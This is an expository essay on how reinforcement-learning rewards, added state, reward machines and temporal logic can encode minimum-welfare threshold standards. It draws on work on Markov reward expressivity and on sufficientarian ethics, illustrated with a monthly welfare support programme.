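# Encoding minimum-level standards for reward-maximising agents with added state, reward machines and temporal logic

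## Decision processes, rewards and histories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that the system's builder writes. A minimum-level standard, or threshold standard, requires some quantity to stay at or above a set level. Subsistence rights and minimum wages have this form, and limits on radiation exposure are similar but set a maximum instead of a minimum. A minimum-level standard does not require maximising the quantity, and a surplus in one month does not obviously make up for a shortfall in another.

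An agent that maximises reward will reliably meet a minimum standard only if someone has written that standard into the reward, the state the agent observes, or a constraint on its actions. How hard this is depends on the wording of the standard. For some standards, a penalty for each bad month is enough. Others depend on what happened in earlier months, and an ordinary reward often cannot express these because it scores each step separately.

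### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r assigns the number r(s, a, s′) to that move. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1.

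The process is called Markov because p makes the next state depend only on the present state and action. Earlier states matter only through their effect on the present one. The modeller therefore has to include in the state any fact about the past that affects what happens next.

Take a support programme that looks after one person. Each month it observes the person's welfare w, a whole number from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 3. It then either supports the person or spends the month's budget on other output. For the sake of illustration, let support raise welfare by one point with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it unchanged, and let spending elsewhere lower welfare by one point with probability 0.6 and otherwise leave it unchanged, with 0 and 10 as the limits. That gives eleven states and two actions. If the programme sees a 4 and spends elsewhere, next month shows a 3 with probability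 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, whatever the earlier months looked like. (A real person's response to support may well depend on how long the bad spell has lasted. In that case w alone would not be a good enough state.)

### Policies, returns and averages

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy π(a | s), such as "support whenever w is 4 or less", gives the probability of each action in the current state. A history-based policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, such as "support whenever w is 4 or less, or has been below 3 at any time in the past six months".

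To compare policies, the designer needs a single figure for each. If a course of events yields rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each additional month of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward a year from now counts for about 0.28 as much as the same reward now. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over every course of events the policy might produce, weighted by probability. Discounting is standard largely for convenience, since, as *EVAL* (2025) explains, it keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite.

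The main alternative for tasks without an end is the long-run average reward, which *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines as

ρ = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Here E stands for expectation. The formula gives the value that the average expected reward over the first n months approaches as n grows. A programme with a fixed end can use the plain total over its lifetime instead. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) also defines a total over an infinite future, but only for rewards that are never negative, because otherwise the sum may have no definite value.

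The choice matters. Suppose the programme earns a reward of 1 for each month of other output and 0 for each month of support.

| Spending plan | Total over 12 months | Discounted return (γ = 0.9) | Long-run average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other output every month | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Alternate, other output first | 6 | 5.26 | 0.5 |
| Alternate, support first | 6 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| Support for 24 months, then other output for ever | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

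The long-run average is the same whether the output starts now or in two years. Likewise, if the reward includes a penalty for each month below 3, spending the first two years below that threshold adds nothing to the long-run average penalty. A designer who wants those two years to count therefore cannot rely on the average alone. The reward in the table has a more basic defect, because it doesn't include welfare at all, and the plan that maximises it lets the person's welfare fall to 0.

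A floor meant to protect a person has to hold throughout that person's own course of events, and a floor on expected welfare does not ensure this by itself. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with processes in which the expected return differs from the return that an individual agent obtains over time. If half of all people in programmes like this one lose contact for good and stay at 0, while the other half settle at 10, expected welfare is 5 every month. This is well above the threshold, although nobody's own welfare is 5.

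### What makes a reward Markov

A Markov reward depends only on the present step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) allow it to be a function of the state, of the state and action, or of the state, action and next state, but never of the history. For example, a reward of plus 1 for a month of other output and minus 20 for a month with welfare below 3 is Markov.

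The restriction buys a great deal of computing power. When the reward depends on the state alone, the value V(s) of following a policy π from state s satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of being at welfare 4, say, is this month's reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the person may be next month. For the support programme this makes eleven linear equations in eleven unknowns. Dynamic programming, the family of methods behind most planning and much of reinforcement learning, rests on equations of this kind.

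If rewards depended on entire histories, each history would add one unknown. Each month the programme has two possible actions with up to two outcomes each, so twelve monthly decisions from a single starting level can produce up to 16.8 million histories. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one reason to doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

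In a finite MDP with a Markov reward, some policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as any policy that remembers the past. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) states this for discounted returns over an infinite horizon, and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* has the matching result for the long-run average. An agent trained on a Markov reward therefore has no incentive to remember anything the state leaves out, even when it can't meet a minimum standard without doing so.

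### When the past changes the verdict

Detecting a breach of the simplest floor takes no memory, because w alone shows whether this month's welfare is below 3. A standard of "no more than two months in a row below 3" does require memory. Suppose one person has had monthly welfare of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another has had 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Both are at 2 this month, and the same action has the same effects on both. But the first person is in their first month below 3, which the standard allows, while the second is in their third in a row, which breaches it. Since w is the same for both people, no function of w alone can distinguish the two cases.

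Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about fairness with 80,000 vaccines for two countries. One plan ships 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other ships 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans end with 40,000 doses each, but under the first plan, which is cheaper, country B waits two months and loses the illness prevention that early doses provide. The final totals don't show this difference. They therefore separate long-term fairness, which looks at the end of the process, from periodic fairness, which looks at set intervals, and anytime fairness, which looks at every step. One of the scoring rules they list scores a history by its worst moment. This is close to what a floor requires, because welfare has stayed at or above 3 exactly when its lowest value so far is at least 3. COVAX, the international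 programme for sharing out COVID-19 vaccines, used an allocation algorithm whose inputs included its own past allocations.

The common remedy is state augmentation, which adds to the state a summary of the past just large enough to determine the verdict. For the rule about consecutive months, a counter c is enough. It returns to 0 whenever welfare is 3 or more, and otherwise goes up by one each month, stopping at 3. The two people above now occupy different states, (2, 1) and (2, 3), and "a penalty whenever c is 3" is an ordinary Markov reward on the pair (w, c). Only 17 such pairs can arise. Adding the counter does not change the probabilities of moving from one welfare level to another. Running totals, reward machines and automata compiled from temporal logic all augment the state in this way, but differ in what they store.

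Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated the idea in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). Their example was a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last few steps. Boutilier and Puterman had shown a year earlier how to add variables by hand for simple requests of this kind, but finding a compact set of variables generally took considerable ingenuity. Bacchus and colleagues let the designer write the rewarded behaviour as a formula about the past. Their algorithm then labels each state with the relevant facts about the past that hold there, and builds an ordinary MDP from the labelled states. An optimal policy for that MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

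Adding labels to the state enlarges the state space. Rewarding a condition that held exactly n steps ago requires labels that record whether it held at each of the last n steps. That makes 2ⁿ labels, or 4,096 for a gap of twelve months with monthly steps. Running totals have an even older precedent: *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar quantity in work by Kreps from 1977. Augmentation is still the usual approach. According to *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), most research on history-dependent rewards has gone into building better states rather than new learning algorithms.

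### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which this is true of a goal. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, and proves that a Markov reward can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical expected utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns time, and requires that adding the same step before two possible futures changes the strength of the preference between them only by a factor that depends on that step.

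Threshold standards challenge the reward hypothesis in more than one way. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that an animal's drives work less like quantities to maximise than like minimum criteria to satisfy, because body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits. They connect this to a formal problem that Bowling and colleagues had identified in goals that combine maximisation with a limit on some expected quantity.

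Suppose the support programme must keep the chance of a breach this year to 10 per cent or less and, within that limit, produce as much as possible. Plan A yields 10 units of output with a 20 per cent chance of a breach, so this rule excludes it in favour of plan B, which yields 6 units with a 5 per cent chance. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the programme carries out its chosen plan or a perfectly safe plan with no output. Choosing A then gives a 10 per cent chance of a breach and 5 expected units, while choosing B gives 2.5 per cent and 3 units. Both are within the limit, so A is now the better choice. This reversal violates independence, which requires that mixing the same alternative into both options leave their order unchanged.

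An absolute floor violates continuity, because under such a floor no gain in output can justify any chance of a breach, however small. Continuity requires some small probability of a breach at which a large gain in output exactly offsets the risk. A designer who attaches a finite penalty to each breach has in effect set that break-even probability.

Added memory does not resolve either of these conflicts, because independence and continuity already apply to complete histories. It does help when the conflict is with the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants a steady total. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or a further 1. The right choice is the opposite of what it first received, so it has to remember that reward. Including the earlier reward in the state resolves the conflict.

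The limits of Markov reward are well studied, and Abel and colleagues proved that it cannot express some tasks. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the main ways of writing down a goal and rate constrained goals, temporal logic and satisficing (aiming for "good enough") as more expressive than Markov reward. They report that constrained goals and temporal logic support dynamic programming. They list the computational advantages of satisficing, the closest of the three to a plain minimum standard, as "Unknown".

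## Stating exactly what the threshold requires

Before writing a reward for the instruction "never let this person's welfare fall below 3", a designer must decide whether a good month can make up for a bad one, and whether the rule must hold in every possible outcome or only with high probability. The designer must also decide how long the rule lasts, whether recovery after a fall counts for anything, and whether the rule covers one person or each of many. A policy that meets the standard under one set of answers can breach it under another.

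This example uses four people's records over four months. Some of the monthly jumps are larger than the support programme's transition probabilities allow, but they make the differences easier to see. The running surplus is the total amount by which welfare has exceeded 3 so far, minus the total shortfall below 3.

| Path | Monthly welfare | Running surplus over 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
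| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 8 | −1, 4, 9, 14 | 6.5 |
| C | 4, 4, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3.5 |
| D | 4, 2, 2, 8 | 1, 0, −1, 4 | 4 |

If welfare must be at least 3 every month, only A passes. If the running surplus must never go negative, A and C pass. If welfare must never be below 3 for two months in a row, A, B and C pass. If the average must be at least 3, all four pass. B has the highest average but fails the first two standards.

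Any path that passes in every month also passes the other three tests. A path whose running surplus never goes negative also averages at least 3, because its final surplus is at least 0. But neither the running-surplus test nor the rule about consecutive months implies the other. Of these two, B passes only the rule about consecutive months, while a path of 8, 2, 2, 2 passes only the running-surplus test. These differences matter when judging an encoding, because an agent trained only on the average may leave a person at 2 for months. An agent that keeps every month at 3 or more will also meet the average, though probably with lower output.

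### Each month or a balance

The main ethical case for minimum standards comes from sufficientarianism. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter if some have more than others. Sufficientarians disagree about when a person must have enough, and the answer seems to depend on the good.

People can save money and store food, so an earlier surplus can cover a later shortfall, and the running surplus is a natural reading for such goods. The standard should state the opening balance, because B fails when its shortfall comes before it has saved anything, but all four paths pass with one point of credit at the start. The standard should also state any limit on saving. If no surplus carries over to the next month, the running-surplus standard becomes the every-month standard. A designer can also treat 3 −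 w as each month's cost and require that the accumulated cost never exceed 0. If this must hold with probability one, it is an anytime constraint, which requires accumulated cost to stay within budget at every step.

Pain and severe illness are harder to offset. Davies (2018), in *Health(care) and the Temporal Subject*, defends a threshold that applies at each moment, using the example of two people who both live to eighty. Their health is scored from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. Adali has a score of 0.2 until she is forty, when a treatment raises it to 0.8. Bilal has perfect health until forty, when an accident leaves him at 0.1. Adali's lifetime total is 8 + 32 = 40 quality-adjusted years, and Bilal's is 40 + 4 = 44. If only lifetime totals count, Adali must get priority, even as Bilal faces forty years of extreme ill health. Davies needs only the premise that Bilal has some claim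 to priority at that point, since the lifetime totals give him none. A floor of 0.5 on the lifetime average has the same defect, because Adali and Bilal both pass it, with averages of 0.5 and 0.55, even though each spends forty years far below 0.5.

Critics reply that a whole life is the natural unit of fairness because it leaves room for compensation and for the results of a person's own choices, and that any shorter period looks arbitrary. Davies accepts lifetime claims alongside momentary ones. He cites Norman Daniels's suggestion that a society does nothing wrong if everyone starts with little wealth and builds it up, but adds that compensation often cannot make up for what a person lost while ill. He also answers that the moment is the only non-arbitrary period shorter than a life, because nothing can average out within it.

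A programme that observes welfare once a month cannot check whether a standard is met at every moment. A monthly figure of 3 may be the average of two weeks at 5 and two weeks at 1, so welfare can meet the every-month standard and still fall below 3 within a month. Longer averaging windows are more lenient. If every two-month average must be at least 3, A, B and C pass but D fails, because its second and third months average 2. With a four-month window, D passes too.

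Philosophers also disagree about how much a brief shortfall matters. Davies thinks even a single moment of agony matters, and that a longer spell matters more because it contains more moments. Axel Gosseries's "continuous sufficiency", which Davies discusses, also limits how far one part of a life can compensate for another, but it does not require people to meet their basic needs every second. The rule against two months running below 3 is closer to Gosseries's view. It would also allow an operation that causes one bad month but relieves long-term pain, as in the path 4, 2, 8, 8. A strict floor for every month would forbid that operation. Davies can accept it too, because he thinks that claims below the threshold are strong but can be outweighed, and that only avoidable shortfalls are unjust. An absolute constraint on every month is therefore stricter than his argument supports.

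### Every outcome, a probability or an expectation

A policy can produce many possible paths, so the standard must also state how many of them have to pass. If a fair coin sets a person's welfare at either 1 or 9, expected welfare is 5, which meets a minimum of 3, but welfare falls below 3 half the time. This lottery fails a standard that every outcome must meet, and it fails any standard that limits the chance of a breach to less than 50 per cent.

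Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return will choose it even if the threshold is 4, which only the first policy is certain to meet.

The way risks combine over time matters as well. One toss of the coin might set welfare for all four months, or there might be a separate toss each month. Expected monthly welfare is 5 in both cases, so a floor on expected welfare treats them alike. The chances of passing the four path standards are:

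| Standard | One toss for all four months | A separate toss each month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every month at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Running surplus never negative | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Never two months running below 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average at least 3 | 1/2 | 15/16 |

A limit on probability also needs a time period, such as "at most a 1 per cent chance in any one month" or "at most a 1 per cent chance over the whole programme". If each month brings an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 11 per cent over a year, 70 per cent over ten years and 100 per cent over an unlimited future.

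Designers may also put the threshold on the expected discounted return. Skalse and Abate define ConSat, an objective that maximises one expected return provided that another is at least c. It ranks policies that fall short of c by how close they come. Such a threshold acts as a balance in which good months can offset bad ones, and discounting gives early months more weight. With γ = 0.9, monthly welfare of 3 for ever gives a discounted return of 30. Four months at 10 followed by 0 for ever gives 34.4, so a threshold of 30 also accepts a plan that leaves the person's welfare at 0 from the fifth month on.

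### How long the duty lasts and what recovery is worth

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler) defines two kinds of obligation that extend over time, each with a trigger, a condition and a deadline. A maintenance obligation requires the condition to hold in every state from the trigger until the deadline. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring the condition about at some point between the trigger and the deadline.

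"From enrolment until discharge, keep welfare at 3 or more" is a maintenance obligation. "Bring welfare up to 3 before the third month after enrolment" is an achievement obligation, which is still met if welfare reaches 3 in time and then falls back to 1. A designer who wants the gain to last must add a maintenance obligation that begins when welfare reaches 3.

If a maintenance obligation has no end date, the agent can breach it in any month, but no finite record can show that the agent has fulfilled it. An achievement obligation with no deadline never becomes overdue, so a programme could leave someone at 2 for years and still be able to comply later.

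The rule against two consecutive months below 3 amounts to a series of achievement obligations. Each month below 3 triggers a duty to be back at 3 or more the next month. D falls below 3 in its second month and is still at 2 in its third, so it breaches the rule. If the person had two months to recover, D would pass, because welfare is 8 in the fourth month. A path of 4, 4, 4, 2 ends with a duty still pending, so the standard needs a rule for whether that counts as a breach when the programme closes.

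A designer who sets a recovery deadline must also specify how likely it must be that the deadline is met. In the support programme, support raises a person from 2 to 3 within one month with probability 0.8, and within two months with probability 0.96. No policy can guarantee recovery by either deadline, so the designer must either accept some chance of failure or allow more time.

Sometimes the fall is itself a breach, and the duty to recover arises only because of it. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, calls this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a formal language can express such duties only if it tolerates violations. An absolute "never" does not tolerate them. After a first month at 2, a path that continues 8, 8, 8 and one that continues 0, 0, 0 have both broken the rule, and the rule provides no reason to prefer the first. Neufeld and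 colleagues instead allow repeated breaches of a maintenance obligation while it remains in force, and attach a penalty to the condition that violates each duty. Counted month by month, the path that recovers has one breach and the other has four.

### One person or each of many

A programme that serves many people can require each of them to stay at or above 3. A limit on the chance of a breach then needs one more choice. If 100 people each face an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them falls below 3 is 63 per cent. The limit may apply to each person separately or to the group as a whole. (Tracking everyone's history separately also takes far more memory.)

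When the budget cannot keep everyone above the threshold, the programme needs a way of ranking the possible results. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, formalise the simplest, which is to count the people who have enough. For a welfare profile a, let n(a, α) be the number of people whose welfare is at least α. Then

a is at least as good as b exactly when n(a, α) ≥ n(b, α).

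Their example has a welfare scale from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 1/2. In profile a, two people have 5/8 and 0. In profile b, they have 3/8 and 1/4. Everyone else has 1 in both profiles. The headcount ranks a higher because one more person reaches the threshold, even though the other person is at the lowest possible level. Total shortfall ranks b higher, because it is 3/8 in b and 1/2 in a.

Alcantud and colleagues prove that the headcount is the only complete ranking with a certain set of four properties. Two are fairly uncontroversial:

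- If some people gain and nobody loses, the result is at least as good as before.
- A person whose welfare is the same in both profiles does not affect the comparison.

The other two are more distinctive:

- At some level of welfare, having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it, however well off the rest are (provided they are all equally well off).
- If a is better than b, raising one person in a to the maximum cannot make a worse than b, whatever happens to that person in b.

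The last property is harsh because it can justify a large loss for one person when another gains almost nothing. A designer who rejects any of the four properties has to reject the headcount. An agent rewarded by headcount with a threshold of 3 gains nothing by raising someone from 0 to 2, so it has a reason to abandon those furthest from the threshold.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, object that the headcount ignores improvements that carry nobody across the line, and that it may recommend very unequal distributions when resources are short. Their alternative, which partly formalises a proposal by the philosopher Roger Crisp, first compares the sum

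Σ [g(uᵢ) − δ]

over everyone whose well-being uᵢ is below the threshold θ. Only if two distributions tie does the comparison move on to people at or above θ. Below the threshold, the function g rises with well-being, but by less and less, so that an extra point helps most when it goes to someone far down. The constant δ is large enough to make every term negative.

One permitted choice is g(u) = −(θ − u)² with δ = k, where k ≥ 0. Each person below the threshold then counts as the square of their shortfall plus a fixed charge k. With θ = 3 and k = 0, one person at level 1 counts as 4 and two people at level 2 together count as 2, so the single deep shortfall is worse. With k = 5 the totals are 9 and 12, so the two shallow shortfalls are worse. The larger the fixed charge, the closer the result comes to a headcount. A designer who sets one penalty for each breach and another for its depth is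 also choosing how to weigh the number of breaches against their depth.

Bossert and colleagues apply the threshold to lifetime well-being. Using monthly welfare in their formula changes the standard, because a simple sum over months and people treats ten months at 2 for one person the same as one month at 2 for each of ten people. Bossert and colleagues also exclude people exactly at the threshold from the group with priority, citing a 1986 result by Donaldson and Weymark that poverty measures cannot satisfy certain desirable axioms if they count people on the line as poor. Alcantud and colleagues also count someone exactly at the threshold as having enough.

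### Good enough for whom

A ranking of this kind gives more than a pass or a fail. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish judgements of right and wrong, which do not come in degrees, from judgements of good and bad, which do. "B breaches the every-month floor" is a judgement of right or wrong. A reinforcement-learning agent also needs a way to determine which of two breaching paths is worse and to choose among paths that all pass.

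Satisficing consequentialism, which Michael Slote defended in the 1980s, permits any outcome that is good enough, even when the agent could do better. Its threshold applies to the overall value of the outcome, whereas a sufficientarian threshold applies to each person's condition. The two are easy to confuse in a reward function. If "good enough" means a total welfare of 30 across ten people, an outcome with three people at 10 and seven at 0 will pass.

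Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, rejects several versions of satisficing consequentialism because each permits an agent to bring about a suboptimal outcome in order to prevent a better one. He thinks that considering the agent's own sacrifice does not solve the problem. Suppose a person in the support programme has a welfare level of 5 and would rise to 8 without help. A rule that requires only a level of at least 3 permits the programme to lower them to 3 and keep them there.

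Whether a trained agent would do this depends on what it maximises once the floor is secure. If it maximises output, as ConSat allows, it will let a person fall from 8 to 3 whenever that frees part of the budget. Some sufficientarians might accept this if 3 really is enough. Alcantud and colleagues cite Paula Casal's distinction between a positive thesis, that bringing people above the threshold is desirable, and a negative thesis, that society should have no distributive concern with what happens above it. A designer who accepts only the positive thesis needs a second objective that includes welfare above the floor.

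With wₜ for welfare in month t, T for the number of months and a threshold of 3, the readings are:

| Name | Requirement or ranking rule | Result on the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every-month floor | wₜ ≥ 3 in every month | Admits A |
| Running-surplus floor | (w₁ − 3) + … + (wₜ − 3) ≥ 0 in every month t, with no opening credit | Admits A and C |
| Consecutive-month limit | Never two months running below 3 | Admits A, B and C |
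| Average floor | (w₁ + … + w_T) / T ≥ 3 | Admits all four paths |
| Recovery deadline | After any month below 3, back to 3 or more within d months | With d = 1, admits A, B and C; with d = 2, all four |
| Sure floor | A chosen path standard holds with probability one | Rejects the lottery between 1 and 9 |
| Chance limit | Probability of breaching a chosen path standard, over a stated period, is at most p | Rejects the lottery if p is below 0.5 |
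| Expectation floor | Expected wₜ ≥ 3 in every month | Admits the lottery |
| Headcount | More people at or above the threshold is better | Ranks 5/8 and 0 above 3/8 and 1/4 |
| Summed shortfall | A smaller total shortfall below the threshold is better | Ranks 3/8 and 1/4 above 5/8 and 0 |
| Satisficing threshold | Overall value is at least x | With x = 30, admits three people at 10 and seven at 0 |

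## Testing whether an ordinary reward is enough

Before adding memory, a designer can check whether a Markov reward on the existing state is enough. That depends on whether the reward only needs to make one good policy optimal or must rank every policy correctly, including the imperfect ones that training tends to produce.

The first demand is easy to meet. Skalse and Abate show that any policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward, such as 0 for the chosen action and −1 for any other. Suppose the support programme's designer wants the policy "support whenever w is 4 or less, otherwise spend elsewhere". The designer only needs to give a reward of 0 for each month that follows this rule and −1 for each month that doesn't.

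To write that reward, though, the designer must already know the right policy, and training is usually meant to find it. The reward also penalises all departures from that policy equally, so supporting someone at a welfare of 9 brings the same penalty of 1 as neglecting someone at 1. This makes no difference to an agent that finds the optimal policy, but Skalse and Abate note that finding it is often impossible in complex environments. An agent that errs in one month out of twenty may make every error by neglecting someone at 1, and this reward gives it no reason to err by supporting someone at 9 instead. Skalse and Abate therefore mostly use the second sense, in which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order.

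### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They consider three forms that the task might take:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every deterministic policy is either acceptable or not.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** The designer may call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
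- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks courses of events of a fixed length, for example by preferring four months at 5 to the path 4, 2, 2, 8.

A floor fits most naturally into the first form, a set of acceptable policies. A reward can capture such a set in two ways, which Abel and colleagues call "equal" and "range". Under the equal criterion, all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state, and every other policy has less. Under the range criterion, acceptable policies may differ in expected return as long as each has a higher one than every unacceptable policy.

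Abel and colleagues' main theorem is that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their example is a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position on the grid doesn't show that.

### Helping at least one of two people

The smallest example in the proofs has two states and two actions, with three of the four policies acceptable. It can represent a duty to help at least one of two people. Suppose Ana and Ben come to the programme in alternate months. Each month the programme either helps that month's person or doesn't, and the state records only whose turn it is.

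Let a₁ be the reward for helping Ana and a₀ the reward for not helping her, with b₁ and b₀ the same for Ben. Starting with Ana, the discounted returns are:

| Policy | Return × (1 − γ²) |
| --- | --- |
| Help both | a₁ + γb₁ |
| Help Ana only | a₁ + γb₀ |
| Help Ben only | a₀ + γb₁ |
| Help neither | a₀ + γb₀ |

A designer who only wants at least one person helped might try to give the first three policies the same return. "Help both" has the same return as "help Ana only" only if b₁ = b₀, and the same return as "help Ben only" only if a₁ = a₀. But then "help neither" also has that return, so the reward no longer discourages the one unacceptable policy.

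The range criterion is easier to satisfy. With a reward of 1 for helping, 0 for not helping and γ = 0.9, the four returns are 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0, so every acceptable policy has a higher return than the unacceptable one. But helping both people scores about twice as much as helping one, so the reward also encodes a preference the designer never had.

That matters when help uses up a budget. If the programme should meet the duty and otherwise produce as much as possible, the best policies are the two that help exactly one person. No Markov reward on this state can place both of them above the other two. The table shows why:

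return(Ana only) + return(Ben only) = return(both) + return(neither)

If each return on the left were higher than each return on the right, the two sums could not be equal. A reward can still make "help Ana only" the single best policy, but then Ben never gets any help.

Skalse and Abate give a quick test for the equal criterion. Leaving aside states the agent never reaches, a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if the set consists of every combination of the actions permitted in each state. "Help at least one" fails because it has to permit not helping on Ana's turn and not helping on Ben's turn, but rule out the combination of the two.

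### Running the test by computer

When the policies are too many to check by hand, a linear program can do it. For each policy π, let

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

This is the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of ρ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so every comparison between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The procedure of Abel and colleagues for the equal criterion is:

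1. List the acceptable policies and their "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute ρ for each policy in both groups.
3. Look for rewards within some fixed range that give all acceptable policies the same return and put them ahead of the fringe by the largest possible margin.
4. If the margin is above 0, those rewards express the task. If it isn't, no Markov reward does.

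Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, with each change improving the return. A path from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one has to pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy can't score higher than the fringe. The procedure can also test the range criterion if step 3 drops the requirement of equal returns and each acceptable policy is required to beat the fringe.

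The support programme has eleven welfare levels and two actions, so there are 2,048 deterministic policies. If the designer accepts every policy that supports the person at welfare level 4 or below, 64 are acceptable, 320 are on the fringe, and the other 1,664 need no checking.

The test fails for this list, though, when welfare starts at 7. The list accepts "always support" and rejects "always support, except at 2", but neither programme ever lets welfare drop below 7, so both produce the same events and therefore the same return. The remedy is to correct the list or average the return over several starting levels, not to add memory.

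The procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but the problem includes the list of acceptable policies, which doubles with every extra state in which both actions are allowed. The designer must also know the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A reward that suits people who respond quickly to support may therefore be wrong for people who respond slowly. But the procedure can search for one reward that works across a finite list of environments.

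Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, an ordinary reward could not express some of the sets. More sets were expressible under the range criterion than under the equal one, and fewer were expressible as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real standards are not random sets, so these results do not show how often an ordinary reward will fail to express a minimum standard in practice.

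A second experiment is closer to ordinary practice. In a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways, the designer accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the reward from the linear program quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to policies that were close to the acceptable ones but did not match them.

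### Thresholds on expected returns

Many designers start with several rewards, such as one for welfare and one for output, and want to combine them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor must stay the same. A weighted sum makes a unit of welfare worth the same amount of output at every level, while a threshold makes that amount change at one point.

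Their objective ConSat maximises one expected return once another reaches a threshold c. If c is 3 and each plan is written as (welfare, output), the plans (2, 1) and (2, 9) fall equally short of the threshold. ConSat ranks them equally, so a weighted sum of welfare and output can match it only if the weight on output is 0. But (5, 1) and (5, 9) both meet the threshold, and ConSat ranks the second higher, so the weight on output must be positive. No weights satisfy both conditions. This conflict disappears only when the threshold has no effect, because every policy meets it or none can exceed it, or when the two rewards already rank policies identically.

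MaxSat, which counts how many expected returns reach their thresholds, fails for a similar reason. With one threshold at 3, returns of 1 and 2 both score 0, so the weight must be 0 for them to tie. A return of 4 then ties with them too, although it should rank higher. The only exception is an environment where the choice of policy doesn't affect whether any threshold is met.

Both objectives place the threshold on a return, which sums rewards over a whole course of events and averages over chance. By contrast, an ordinary reward can directly encode a threshold on this month's welfare, because "the number of people at 3 or more this month" is a function of the present state (if the state includes everyone's welfare).

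An ordinary reward may fail to make the best policy score highest, even if the designer doesn't need it to reproduce the full ranking. Suppose supporting someone all the time gives a welfare return of 5 and no output, while never supporting them gives a welfare return of 1 and an output of 10. With a welfare floor of 3, the best plan is an even mixture, which yields welfare of 3 and output of 5. If the reward is output plus λ times welfare, the three plans score 5λ, λ + 10 and 3λ + 5. The mixture's score is always halfway between the other two, so it is never the only plan with the highest score. At λ = 2.5 all three score 12.5, and the agent has no reason to avoid the one that breaches the floor.

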